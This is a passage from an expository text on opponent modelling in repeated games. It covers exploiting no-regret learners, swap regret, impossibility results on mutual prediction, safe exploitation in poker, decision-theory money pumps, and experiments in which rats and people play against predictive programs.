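After the first half, Middle's total is so poor that the learner avoids it for the rest of the game, even though it is the best response to Bottom. The modeller averages about 0.9 per round. Deng and colleagues' version approaches 1 per round, and the same plan works against every mean-based learner.

The learner has almost no regret, because it earned −1 in total and the best single actions, Middle and Right, would each have earned 0. But in each of the 449 rounds when it played Right, Middle would have earned 1.

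Swap regret detects this kind of mistake. For each action the learner used, we calculate how much more the best replacement would have earned in the rounds where the learner used that action. Swap regret is the sum of these amounts, which is 450 in this game. For a no-swap-regret learner, this total grows more slowly than T, so the learner would have had to switch from Right to Middle soon after the modeller settled on Bottom, leaving the modeller with −2 a round.

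Deng and colleagues prove that a modeller cannot average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a no-swap-regret learner. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the frequencies of the modeller's moves amount to a mixed strategy. If those rounds make up a substantial share of the game, Right must be a best response to that mixed strategy, or close to one, because the learner has no swap regret. The modeller's average in those rounds is then what it could have earned by committing to the mixed strategy, which by definition is no more than the Stackelberg value. The same holds for the learner's other actions.

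A learner with two actions has no swap regret if it has no ordinary regret, so 15.5 is also the most a modeller can average in the game between the two firms. For games with more actions, Deng and colleagues cite a method by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour that converts any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one. A designer who expects skilled opponents can use this method to close the gap.

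### Teaching an opponent that cannot see your payoffs

Schipper considers opponents whose learning leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game that has one in non-random strategies. We would expect these opponents to be harder to manipulate. He assumes their rules are uncoupled, meaning a player uses its own payoffs and the observed moves but not the other side's payoffs.

A modeller can exploit this by playing as if its own payoffs were different. Consider a second version of the game between the firms, in which large output earns the modeller 17 or 14 instead of 15 or 9. Large output is then always better for the modeller, so the equilibrium is large output for the modeller and small output for the learner. The learner's own payoffs are the same in both versions, so its rule responds to the modeller's play in the same way. If the modeller plays the original game as it would have played the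 second, the learner will settle on small output. The modeller then earns 15 instead of 13, and the learner earns 7 instead of 13.

Schipper proves that, on average over all two-player games with a non-random equilibrium, this kind of teaching earns the modeller at least what it could get by committing to a single action. This is strictly more than it would earn by using an equilibrium-seeking rule itself, so if everyone used such a rule, each player would have an incentive to abandon it. The incentive disappears only in special classes of games, such as those in which one outcome is best for both players.

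One objection is that people who need a learning rule because they cannot work out how to play a game are unlikely to work out how best to teach an opponent. Schipper replies that some experimental subjects do teach. In a 2010 experiment he describes, people played a similar market game against a computer that always responded optimally to their last move, and one person settled into a repeating cycle of four quantities.

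### How hard the best plan is to find

A modeller may know that training the opponent would help but not be able to work out how best to do it. Ahmadi and colleagues study this problem for count-based learners, whose next move depends only on how often the modeller has played each action. They define the deception bonus as the extra payoff from the best sequence of moves compared with the best public commitment. Their example is a pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money.

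The bonus can be zero, such as when the opponent has one action that is best whatever the modeller does. To measure it in more typical games, Ahmadi and colleagues generated games with random payoffs and calculated the modeller's best plan against follow-the-leader, a rule that picks the action that would have earned the most against the modeller's past moves. The bonus was much larger on average in zero-sum games than in other games, and it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. This does not contradict Deng and colleagues' limit for zero-sum games, because follow-the-leader does not randomise and so cannot guarantee low regret.

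The best plan may require very long preparation. In one of Ahmadi and colleagues' games, the modeller has five actions and can earn a large payoff only when the learner plays one particular action. The learner plays it only after the modeller has used its other four actions in the exact proportions 4,199 : 3,553 : 2,717 : 2,431. The modeller must therefore play 12,900 rounds, earning nothing, before it can collect the payoff in round 12,901.

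A count-based learner ignores the order of past moves, so a computer can find the best plan against it by working through every possible combination of counts. With two actions and 1,000 rounds, there are about 1,000 possible combinations at the end of the game, but the number rises steeply with each further action. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that guaranteeing even 1% of the best payoff against follow-the-leader is NP-hard, including in zero-sum games. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can give that guarantee for every game.

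Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove a similar result for mean-based learners in general games. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a sequence of moves whose average payoff per round is within a certain fixed amount of the best possible, even if the modeller can randomise and knows the learner's rule exactly. In zero-sum games against a no-regret learner, the problem is easy because best-responding each round is close to optimal, but the modeller can gain very little.

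A modeller can still aim for a good plan instead of the best one. If the learner remembers only the last m rounds and payoffs are never negative, Ahmadi and colleagues show how to guarantee at least half of the best total. They divide the game into blocks of m rounds. The best plan earns at least half its total in either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered blocks. The modeller can therefore collect payoffs in that set of blocks and use the others only to set up the learner's memory. When the number of actions is fixed, the computing time grows only polynomially with m.

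A modeller that has a list of possible learners but doesn't know which one it faces can prepare a plan for each, try them all and gradually favour the plan that earns the most. In a long game, this secures about half of the best payoff, provided the modeller has a neutral action it can use to clear the learner's memory between trials.

### Opponents that also model you

The learners so far follow known methods and take no account of the modeller's aims. An opponent that models the modeller is harder to predict. Suppose that in matching pennies the modeller expects the predictor to name heads, so it decides to press tails. If the predictor works this out, it will name tails, and the modeller's forecast will be wrong.

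Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that two players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule will learn to predict each other, as long as each initially gave the other's actual strategy a positive probability. This requirement is known as a grain of truth. Foster and Young summarise the result in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001).

The requirement is demanding, even though the probability can be as small as we like. Each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the other, so the list of strategies a player considers possible has to include best responses to beliefs about lists like its own.

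Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, illustrates the difficulty with two players who each believe that the other is tossing a coin of unknown bias, and who consider every bias possible. If one player were tossing such a coin, the other would learn its bias. But a player who estimates that its opponent plays heads 60% of the time has a definite best response, and it plays that response with certainty until its estimate crosses the point of indifference. So neither player tosses a coin. Each is in effect certain that it is the more sophisticated player, and neither considers the other's actual strategy possible.

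Nachbar proves that this happens in a large class of repeated games, where no beliefs can meet all three of the following conditions.

- Learnability: if the opponent uses any strategy on a player's list, the player's forecasts eventually become accurate in nearly every round.
- Consistency: each player has a best response to its own beliefs that is on the other player's list.
- Diversity: the lists are not too narrow or too different from each other. For example, a list that includes a strategy should also include simple variations on it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails exchanged.

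His proof gives each strategy an "evil twin", an opposing strategy against which the player would do better by switching to something else once its forecasts became accurate. If the modeller in matching pennies follows a deterministic rule, one evil twin is a predictor that always names the side the rule will choose. If the modeller tosses a coin, an evil twin is a predictor that always names heads, since pressing tails would win every round. When the lists are diverse, each strategy's evil twin is on the opposing list. A player that can learn to predict everything on its list would therefore learn to predict the evil twin, so its own strategy could not have been a best response to its beliefs.

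An earlier version of the theorem, in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997), showed that under a similar diversity condition each player chooses a strategy that the other was certain it would not use. The later version shows that the problem remains when players may randomise and accept payoffs slightly below the best.

Narrow lists can avoid the problem. In a prisoner's dilemma example from Kalai and Lehrer, each strategy on the list cooperates until a set round, or until the other player defects, and then defects for ever. A best response to any beliefs about which of these strategies the opponent is using is also on the list, so two players who use the list can learn to predict each other. But neither player allows for other simple strategies, such as tit-for-tat.

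### Matching pennies with private payoffs

Foster and Young assume that each player always chooses a best response to its forecasts, but they assume nothing about the players' lists, or even about whether the players use Bayes' rule. They also assume that neither player knows exactly how much the other values each outcome. In their version of matching pennies, the loser buys the winner an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which sides they chose.

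Suppose first that both players care only about the current round. If one player is certain to choose a particular side, an opponent who predicts well will know this and also choose a side with certainty. One of them must then lose, and the loser would have chosen differently if its forecast had been right. Both forecasts can therefore be accurate only if at least one player is randomising.

A player that always best-responds will randomise only when both choices have the same expected payoff. Suppose that winning with heads is worth $1 to the modeller, winning with tails is worth $1.10, and losing costs $1 either way. The modeller is indifferent only if it expects the predictor to name heads with probability 20/41, or about 48.8%. It always chooses heads if its forecast is 48% and tails if its forecast is 49%.

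There is no reason for the forecast to be exactly 20/41. After any number of rounds, only finitely many histories are possible, so a learning rule can produce only finitely many forecasts. Foster and Young draw each player's payoffs at random from a continuous range before the game starts, so the payoffs have zero chance of exactly fitting one of those forecasts. In every round, therefore, at least one player's forecast is wrong.

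Foster and Young extend the argument to players who plan ahead. They prove that, whatever learning rules these players use, their forecast probabilities differ substantially from the true ones in a positive fraction of rounds. Better algorithms would not help, since the theorem already allows for unlimited computing power.

The argument depends on private payoffs and exact optimisation. If both players know that every round is played for $1, they can each toss a fair coin and correctly forecast that the other will do the same. A player who accepted anything within a cent of the best payoff could randomise even when only nearly indifferent.

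The theorem is also about what the players can predict. Foster and Young point out that an observer may still find regularities in the players' average behaviour. For example, if each player in ordinary matching pennies best-responds to the other's past frequencies, heads and tails each come up about half the time in the long run. An observer could predict these averages while the players kept making poor forecasts of each other's next move.

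### A reply that uses reflective oracles

Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation may never finish, because each has to simulate the other's simulation of itself. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) avoids this by constructing a broad set of strategies that contains best responses to beliefs about which strategies in the set an opponent is using. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) corrects and extends the result.

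Both papers give the players access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. For example, a player can ask whether a program will output heads with probability above one half. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability equals the stated figure, in which case it may answer at random.

A reflective oracle can avoid a contradiction by answering at random. Wyeth and colleagues describe a program that queries the oracle on whether the program is more likely to output heads than tails, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs heads half the time, which is the only case in which the oracle may answer at random. Every reflective oracle must treat this program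 in the same way.

The players' list consists of every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including all computable strategies and best responses to beliefs about the list. A player can give each of these strategies a positive prior probability, so its beliefs contain a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues use Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to show that in a known repeated game, play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up choosing roughly as if they were tossing a fair coin.

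Wyeth and colleagues give up the assumption of Nachbar's theorem called "purity". As they summarise it, purity means that for every random strategy on the list there is also a deterministic one that only makes choices to which the random strategy gives more than some minimum probability. Their list breaks this condition because it contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for what the t-th program would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic program has a number, so each one must depart from this strategy in at least one round.

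Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply either, because this approach requires computable payoffs, which cannot take arbitrary values from a continuous range. The oracle also fills in the probabilities for programs that never finish. How it does this affects the players' beliefs, and Wyeth and colleagues argue that it can make the expected payoffs of heads and tails exactly equal, so that a player who always best-responds can still randomise.

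The solution relies on a reflective oracle, which no program can implement exactly. At least one such oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge on the right answer but can't compute how close the latest one is. The players must also share the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for real people. They speculate that it might be reasonable for people who share a culture.

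Even with an oracle, the modeller gains no advantage in matching pennies. It learns to predict the probability of each guess, but that probability is about one half. Two equally capable players can therefore have accurate beliefs about each other and still have nothing to exploit.

### Partners that adapt in unknown ways

Most real opponents are neither standard learning algorithms nor perfect reasoners, so a modeller may know only that the other side adapts somehow. This is a problem even when both sides want to cooperate. In *On The Impossibility Of Learning To Cooperate With Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every possible adaptive partner, even if each partner would cooperate with some fixed strategy. Vengeful partners alone make this impossible, because any opening move may lead one of them to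 punish the learner permanently.

Ordinary regret does not measure what a modeller loses in such games. A modeller that always defects against tit-for-tat has zero regret, because defecting was the best reply to every move tit-for-tat actually made. But it would have earned 3 a round instead of 1 by always cooperating.

A more useful measure compares the modeller's payoff with what another strategy would have earned, given how the opponent would have reacted to it. Liu and colleagues can limit this shortfall only when the influence of past rounds fades quickly, as it does with tit-for-tat but not with grim trigger.

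## Limiting the loss when the model is wrong

Suppose the newcomer believes the button program predicts heads 55% of the time, when the true figure is 48%. She always presses tails and expects to gain 10 cents a round, but she loses 4 cents a round on average. If she had known nothing about the program and tossed a coin to choose, she would have broken even on average.

*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* bounds the effect of such errors on the modeller's average payoff. If the model is off by at most δ for each of the opponent's N moves, and no payoff is larger than M, the average payoff differs from the forecast by at most M × N × δ. Here that is 1 × 2 × 0.07 = 14 cents, which equals the gap between the gain she expected and the loss she made.

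A small error therefore does limited harm while the opponent's behaviour stays fixed. The greater danger is that the best response can be extreme even when the forecast is only slightly better than even. Whether the forecast is 55% or 95%, the newcomer's best response is to press tails every time, and a program that detected this could name tails every time and win $1 a round.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured the loss from using a wrong model in two-player Texas hold'em. They modelled seven poker programs, typically from five million hands each, and computed a best response to each model. They then played every response against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium player. Results are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

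The best response to a program called A60 won 2,170 from A60 but lost 701 to another program, A80. A60 was a very weak player, yet all six responses designed for other programs lost to it. Even a small mismatch between the model and the opponent reduced winnings. The programs S1239 and S1399 differed only in how long the same algorithm had run, but the best response to S1399 won only 75 from S1239, compared with 106 for the best response to S1239.

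### Mixing a best response with an equilibrium strategy

In matching pennies, the modeller can play its best response to the predicted guess with probability λ and toss a coin otherwise. If the prediction is right, the modeller averages λ dollars, which is 1 − λ less than the best response would have earned. If the prediction is wrong, the modeller averages −λ dollars, which is 1 + λ less than the other button would have earned. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that no strategy improves on this trade-off, because any strategy that falls short by at most 1 − λ when the prediction is right must fall short by at least 1 + λ when it is wrong.

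Larger games allow a better trade-off between gains against the model and worst-case loss. In Johanson and colleagues' restricted Nash response, the modeller solves an altered game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play freely, and the modeller can't see which case applies. The solution is an equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1. They prove that no strategy with the same or a smaller worst-case loss does better against the model than this solution.

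In matching pennies, this method switches abruptly from safe play to full exploitation as p rises. Suppose the model predicts that the opponent plays heads 60% of the time. If p is below 5/6, the free part of the opponent's play can bring heads back to 50%, so the modeller tosses a coin. Above 5/6 it can't, and the modeller always plays tails. Poker involves far more decisions, so the modeller can shift gradually between the two extremes.

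In their simplified version of poker, Johanson and colleagues chose p separately for each opponent so that the worst-case loss was close to 100. The table shows four of the seven cases. The averages cover all eight opponents, including the near-equilibrium player.

| Program modelled | Best response, against that program | Best response, average | Restricted response, against that program | Restricted response, average |
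|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

Restricting the response gave up nearly three quarters of the winnings from A60 but almost nothing against S1399. It also protected only partly against a wrong model. The restricted response to A60 averaged about 7 against the other seven opponents, while the near-equilibrium player averaged about 51, so a modeller that expected A60 and met one of the others would, on average, have done better without a model.

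The restricted responses were more useful as a set than individually. Johanson and colleagues had a learning program choose among four of them in 1,000-hand matches against two competition programs it had no models of. The learning program won more than the near-equilibrium player did, but it did poorly when given four plain best responses instead.

Li and Huang add a check before the finished strategy is played. The modeller computes how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and rejects the strategy if that amount exceeds a set limit. A wrong model can then reduce the winnings but cannot push the expected loss above the limit. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, they compared two ways of using the same model with equal weight on caution. The two earned similar amounts, but playing the full best response in half of all hands could lose up to 2.04 chips a hand, while a restricted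 response could lose at most 0.15.

A larger budget allows more profit but gives less protection. Against six test opponents, raising the budget from 0.15 to 0.30 chips a hand increased the average gain from 0.160 to 0.234. The check works only in games small enough for the modeller to compute the worst case exactly.

### Staking only what the opponent has given away

A loss limit of 15 cents per round still allows a total loss of $150 over 1,000 rounds. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm avoid this by risking only the winnings that come from an opponent's mistakes. According to Jeary and Turrini, the two had conjectured that exploiting an opponent always puts the value of the game at risk, but disproved this themselves in 2015.

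Ganzfried and Sandholm's condition for safe exploitation is that the modeller has some equilibrium strategy to which the opponent's play is not a best response. They call such play a gift, because the opponent earns less than it could have even against a modeller that takes no risks.

Ordinary matching pennies does not meet the condition. The modeller's only equilibrium strategy is to flip a fair coin, and every guess does equally well against a fair coin. To profit from a program that always names heads, the modeller must therefore favour tails, which risks losing money. The modeller can exploit such a program, but cannot guarantee at least breaking even on average while doing so.

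Suppose instead that the program may also decline to guess, which pays the modeller 25 cents whichever button she presses. The value of the game is still $0, so each refusal is a 25-cent gift to her. She keeps a balance that starts at zero. After each round, she adds the average amount her strategy would earn against the program's actual move and subtracts the value of the game. She may play any strategy whose worst-case loss is no larger than the balance.

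After one refusal the balance is 25 cents, so the modeller may press tails 62.5% of the time. The balance then rises to 50 cents if the program names heads, or falls to zero if it names tails, in which case the modeller goes back to flipping a coin. Lucky wins do not add to the balance, because it is calculated from the average result over the modeller's random choices. In poker, where some moves stay hidden, the modeller assumes that those moves were the best the opponent could have made.

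One version of the method waits to play a full best response until the balance covers that response's worst-case loss. In this example that takes four refusals, and the modeller misses smaller gains in the meantime. The method also needs an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for the largest poker games. Jeary and Turrini's version starts from an approximate equilibrium strategy and guarantees only that strategy's worst-case payoff.

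*Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) gives the modeller a small allowance to risk, so it can start acting on its model without first receiving a gift. In matching pennies the allowance is $1 in the first round, and each later round t adds 1/t dollars plus the average result of the previous round's strategy. If every prediction is wrong, the modeller risks $1, then 50 cents, then 33 cents, and so on. Its expected loss over T rounds cannot exceed 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T dollars, which is about $5.19 for 100 rounds and $9.79 for 10,000. The average loss per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, but a short game can still end in a loss. An allowance that shrinks more slowly lets the modeller act on its model sooner but exposes it to larger early losses.

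McCracken and Bowling tested this on 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors contest, each of which played 1,000 games against every other entrant in 50 tournaments. The allowance significantly raised the scores of 15 programs and did not significantly lower any. All 24 finished with positive scores, including five that had negative scores without it. The gains went mainly to weak programs, whose models failed most often.

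Outside zero-sum games, the modeller can protect a guaranteed payoff instead. Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, describe a method with separate settings for confidence in the prediction and the risk the modeller will tolerate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a modeller that insists on at least 1 point a round can never cooperate. If it will accept an average of 0.9, it can cooperate in one round in ten.

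### Feigned weakness

An opponent can also create false evidence. Suppose the button program names heads in 40 rounds while the newcomer watches and chooses her presses by tossing a coin. The program loses nothing on average during those rounds. When she begins to press tails every time, it switches to tails and wins $1 a round until she reacts. A modeller that trains a learner and then switches uses the same trick.

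An opponent may change strategy without having planned to from the start. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* describes a poker player who looks conservative only because of the cards they were dealt, realises that others must see them that way, and starts playing aggressively to take advantage of it.

Li and Huang tested the trap with an opponent that displayed a strong bias and then switched to the best response to the modeller's strategy. Without a budget, the modeller lost 1.25 chips a hand on average and as much as 3.24 in a single hand. With a budget of 0.15, it lost 0.009 a hand on average.

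The gift account gives stronger protection, because the opponent must first lose as much as it can later win back. The modeller has to track the account in money rather than rounds won, since an opponent could deliberately lose a few $1 bets and then win one for $100.

A method that protects against deception may still win little from an honest opponent. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) distinguishes safety against deceptive opponents from winning well with an inaccurate model, and finds that most earlier methods achieve only one of them.

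### When to stop

A modeller can also abandon its model when the predictions start to fail. Suppose the newcomer's model should win 90% of her rounds, and she wants to know quickly if it has become no better than a coin toss. She keeps a score that starts at 1. After a loss she multiplies it by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and after a win by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. If the score falls below 1, she resets it to 1, so that earlier wins don't delay her in detecting a recent failure. When the score reaches 100, she goes back to tossing a coin.

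Three losses in a row always trigger the alarm, so if the program starts winning every round, she loses at most $3 before she stops. If her chance of winning drops to one half, the alarm takes about nine rounds to trigger, but she breaks even on average over those rounds. While the model is still good, a false alarm occurs about once in 600 rounds, and she then forgoes $0.80 a round until she resumes. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms, but the alarm would take longer to trigger when the model is wrong.

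This rule limits the loss from one change, but a program could take up to $3 more each time she resumed by faking the same weakness again. She should therefore also set a limit on her total loss in advance.

While she tosses the coin, she can keep recording the model's predictions and comparing them with the program's guesses. The pattern of errors may show what went wrong.

| Sign | Likely fault |
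|---|---|
| Accuracy drops at some point and stays low | The opponent has changed its rule |
| The model predicts well on paper but fails when the modeller bets on it | The opponent is adapting or feigning weakness |
| The errors follow one particular kind of history | The model leaves out a special case |
| After identical histories, the guess varies with the modeller's press | The program is reading the choice |
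| The predictions are right but the winnings fall short | The payoff table is wrong, as in Blum and Dutz's six-action game |

Demanding too much proof before acting can also lose money or miss winnings. One of the rules that Li and Huang compared tested a suspected weakness in one hand in ten until its winnings confirmed it. Against three of 24 opponents, the tests never settled the question, and the rule lost money by continuing them. Li and Huang's own method avoided those losses but often waited a long time before acting. If an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%, the method needs about 1,000 observations to confirm the difference, and 800 hands supply only a few dozen for each type of situation. Against three opponents whose mistakes were worth at least 1.30 chips a hand, the method earned nothing in 800 hands because the situation in which they erred came up too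 rarely.

### A model that leaves out one's own choice

A modeller may also wrongly treat the opponent's move as independent of the modeller's own choice. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe an offer that, in their view, leads a causal decision theorist to make this mistake.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer cannot randomize in a way that the seller can't foresee.

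The box the buyer takes contains money only if the seller was wrong, so a purchase brings an average of

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

If the seller is right 90% of the time, the buyer's average payoff is 0.10 × $3 − $1 = −$0.70, so evidential decision theory recommends buying nothing.

A causal reasoner knows the seller's accuracy too, but treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the seller predicted a purchase of box 1 or box 2, and p₀ the probability that she predicted no purchase. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a probability of one half or more. Buying that box has a causal expected gain of at least

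0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Over 100 such offers, a buyer who reasons causally expects to gain at least $50 but loses $25 on average. That average loss rises to $70 if the seller predicts correctly 90% of the time. Studying the seller's record doesn't help, because whatever the buyer learns, their probabilities that each box contains money still add up to at least 1. Right after choosing, the buyer accepts that the box they bought is probably empty and wishes they had bought the other one.

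A causal theorist might object that this average is itself in dispute, so Oesterheld and Conitzer add a second version in which the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The causal reasoner expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so they pay the $0.20. They could have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

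### The causal theorists' replies

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several defences of causal decision theory, including denying that anyone can predict a careful buyer. That defence would have to rule out any accuracy above 50%, because the seller can profit from it by changing the prize. At 60% accuracy, any prize between $2 and $2.50 will tempt a causal reasoner while leaving less than $1, on average, in the box they choose. People are at least that predictable in similar games. One online rock-paper-scissors program reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

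A buyer could gain $0.50 on average by flipping a hidden coin to choose a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a buyer following ordinary causal decision theory never strictly prefers the coin, and that the seller could empty both boxes if she saw the buyer use one.

Another reply is that such offers are outside the theory's scope and so are not a fair test of it. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this reply unattractive because the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show the theory's strengths.

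Causal theorists can also argue that advice can reasonably change over time. In Newcomb's problem, their theory recommends committing to one box before the predictor examines the agent, but taking both once the boxes are filled. Evidential decision theory's advice changes in a similar way when both boxes are transparent. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to justify a change, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. They admit that people dispute whether sequences of choices are a fair test of a decision theory, but the original offer involves only one choice.

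Some causal theorists would rather amend the theory. Under one amendment, a choice is acceptable only if it still looks best once the buyer knows they will make it. No option passes this test. A buyer who knows they will take one box should prefer the other, and a buyer who knows they will decline should expect money in both boxes and so prefer to buy one. Under another amendment, the buyer follows the plan they would have committed to on Monday. This avoids the $0.20 fee but doesn't change the result of the single offer, where the buyer still loses on average.

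A more successful amendment lets the buyer consider several probability distributions and judge each option by its expected value under the distribution that is worst for it. Box 1 is probably empty under one distribution and box 2 is probably empty under another, so the buyer buys neither. In Newcomb's problem, a person following the same rule still takes both boxes, because that is better under every distribution.

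## How people and animals have fared against predictors

A player can hold a predictor to 50% accuracy without learning anything about its rule, as the student did against Aaronson's program, but will only break even. To make money, the newcomer must make the button program guess wrong more than half the time, which requires predicting its guesses.

### Rats that modelled the predictor and rats that gave up

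In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014) had rats play a version of matching pennies. In each trial, a rat chose the left or right port, and a computer predicted the choice from the rat's earlier behaviour. The rat could get a reward only if the prediction was wrong, so choosing at random would have earned a reward in half the trials.

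The weakest of the three predictors looked for a preference for one side after particular recent choices and rewards, but ignored any preference below a set threshold. The medium-strength predictor worked the same way without the threshold. Both looked back no more than three steps, according to *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*. The strongest used boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak trends in the data into one strong prediction.

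Against the weakest predictor, 12 rats earned a reward in 41.6% of trials in their first session. At $1 a round, that would mean losing about $0.17 a round on average. In later sessions some rats earned a reward in as many as 60% of trials, equivalent to winning $0.20 a round, which luck could not plausibly explain. Tervo and colleagues conclude that these rats had learned part of the predictor's rule. For example, a rat could earn more rewards by favouring the left port after a certain pattern until the computer began to predict left, then switching to the right.

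The stronger predictors were better at finding patterns. Tervo and colleagues replayed the choices that rats had made against the weakest predictor. Those choices had earned 41.6%, but would have earned 34.4% against the medium predictor and 30.6% against the strongest. Yet rats that faced the stronger predictors earned about as much in their first session as rats that faced the weakest one, because they chose less predictably.

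The rats' less predictable choices might still have come from a more elaborate model of the predictor. To test this, Tervo and colleagues changed the task without signalling the change to the rats. The computer now always rewarded one three-step sequence, such as left-left-right, and otherwise gave occasional rewards that weakly favoured unpredictable choices. Choosing at random earned a reward in about 16% of trials, compared with 33% for repeating the sequence perfectly.

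By the third session, eight rats that had previously faced the medium predictor were earning 23.8%, about as much as rats with more than 15 sessions of practice. Sixteen rats that had faced the strongest predictor were earning only 14.5%, no better than random choice. The two groups had produced the rewarded sequence about equally often in the first session, so they had similar chances to notice it. The rats that had faced the strongest predictor had apparently stopped paying attention to the results of their choices.

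Tervo and colleagues also temporarily silenced the anterior cingulate cortex, where earlier research suggests that animals keep their model of a task. This did not change the rewards of rats facing the strongest predictor. Against the medium predictor, it raised the reward rate from 44.5% to 47.6%, so trying to model that predictor had been reducing the rats' rewards. In the button game, the same reduction would increase the average loss from about $0.05 a round to $0.11.

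The rats that gave up could still learn. When Tervo and colleagues suppressed the signals that release noradrenaline, a chemical messenger, in the same brain region, rats that had faced the strongest predictor learned the hidden sequence. They earned 22.2% by the third session.

This experiment tests both model fitting and the decision to abandon a model. Against the strongest predictor, the rats earned a reward in about 48% of trials, so abandoning their model kept their success rate close to half. But they kept ignoring results after the predictor was gone, and missed much easier rewards.

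People may also resort to random choice too readily. In the competitive game in *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure*, players tended to choose more randomly after a loss. The players who did this most were the least successful against both simulated and real opponents. The paper also describes random choice as a safe default against a strong opponent.

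### How complex a rule people can learn

In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, Brockbank and Vul (2021) tested which patterns people can detect and change. They randomly assigned each of 194 students to play 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of eight computer programs. Students earned three points for a win and lost one for a defeat. Each program looked for one kind of pattern in the student's moves, predicted the next move and played whatever would beat it. Nobody told the students how their opponent worked.

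One of the simplest programs used only how each of the student's moves related to the one before. A player can repeat a move, shift up to the move that beats it (from rock to paper) or shift down to the move that loses to it (from rock to scissors). The program counted how often the student did each and predicted the most common one.

A player who knows this rule can predict the program's move whenever one count is ahead. Suppose she has just played rock and has mostly shifted up so far. The program expects paper and plays scissors, so she wins by repeating rock. Once repeats become her most common choice, she wins by shifting down, and once downward shifts become the most common, she wins by shifting up.

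Other programs kept separate counts for different situations. Brockbank and Vul measure a program's complexity by the number of counts it needs. The last column of the table below shows how many times a student would meet each situation in 300 rounds if all were equally common.

| What the program tracks | Counts | Situations | Rounds per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts from the student's or the program's last move | 3 | 1 | 300 |
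| What the student does after each possible last move or result | 9 | 3 | 100 |
| What the student does after each combination of two earlier events, such as the student's last two moves | 27 | 9 | About 33 |

Students could detect that a program was exploiting a simple bias, and they often exploited the program in return. They reliably lost to programs that tracked more complex patterns, although they could have broken even by moving at random.

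If the button program uses the last five presses, 300 rounds would contain only about nine examples of each of the 32 patterns. Without a computer to keep count, the newcomer would probably struggle to learn such a rule from feedback.

Complexity may not be the only reason the students lost. The more strongly people had shown a pattern when playing each other in an earlier experiment, the more often the program that tracked it won (a correlation of 0.96), so the most successful programs may have won partly because they had more to exploit. Brockbank and Vul also note that people can learn repeated sequences of up to ten items in other tasks, which suggests that memory for long sequences is not the main obstacle.

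Practice can help people become less predictable. In a 1986 study that Brockbank and Vul describe, participants repeatedly saw measurements of the patterns in sequences they had meant to be random. By the end, those measurements could not distinguish their sequences from a computer's. This skill would protect a player from a predictor that looked for the same patterns, but it would not let the player anticipate what the predictor would do.

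Opponents with fixed patterns test model fitting more directly, because the player doesn't need to hide their own habits. *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024) tested how complex a pattern people can detect in such opponents. *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition*, which models the same behaviour with a large language model agent, reports that people readily exploited simple transitions, such as always playing rock after paper, but struggled to detect more complex dependencies on earlier moves.

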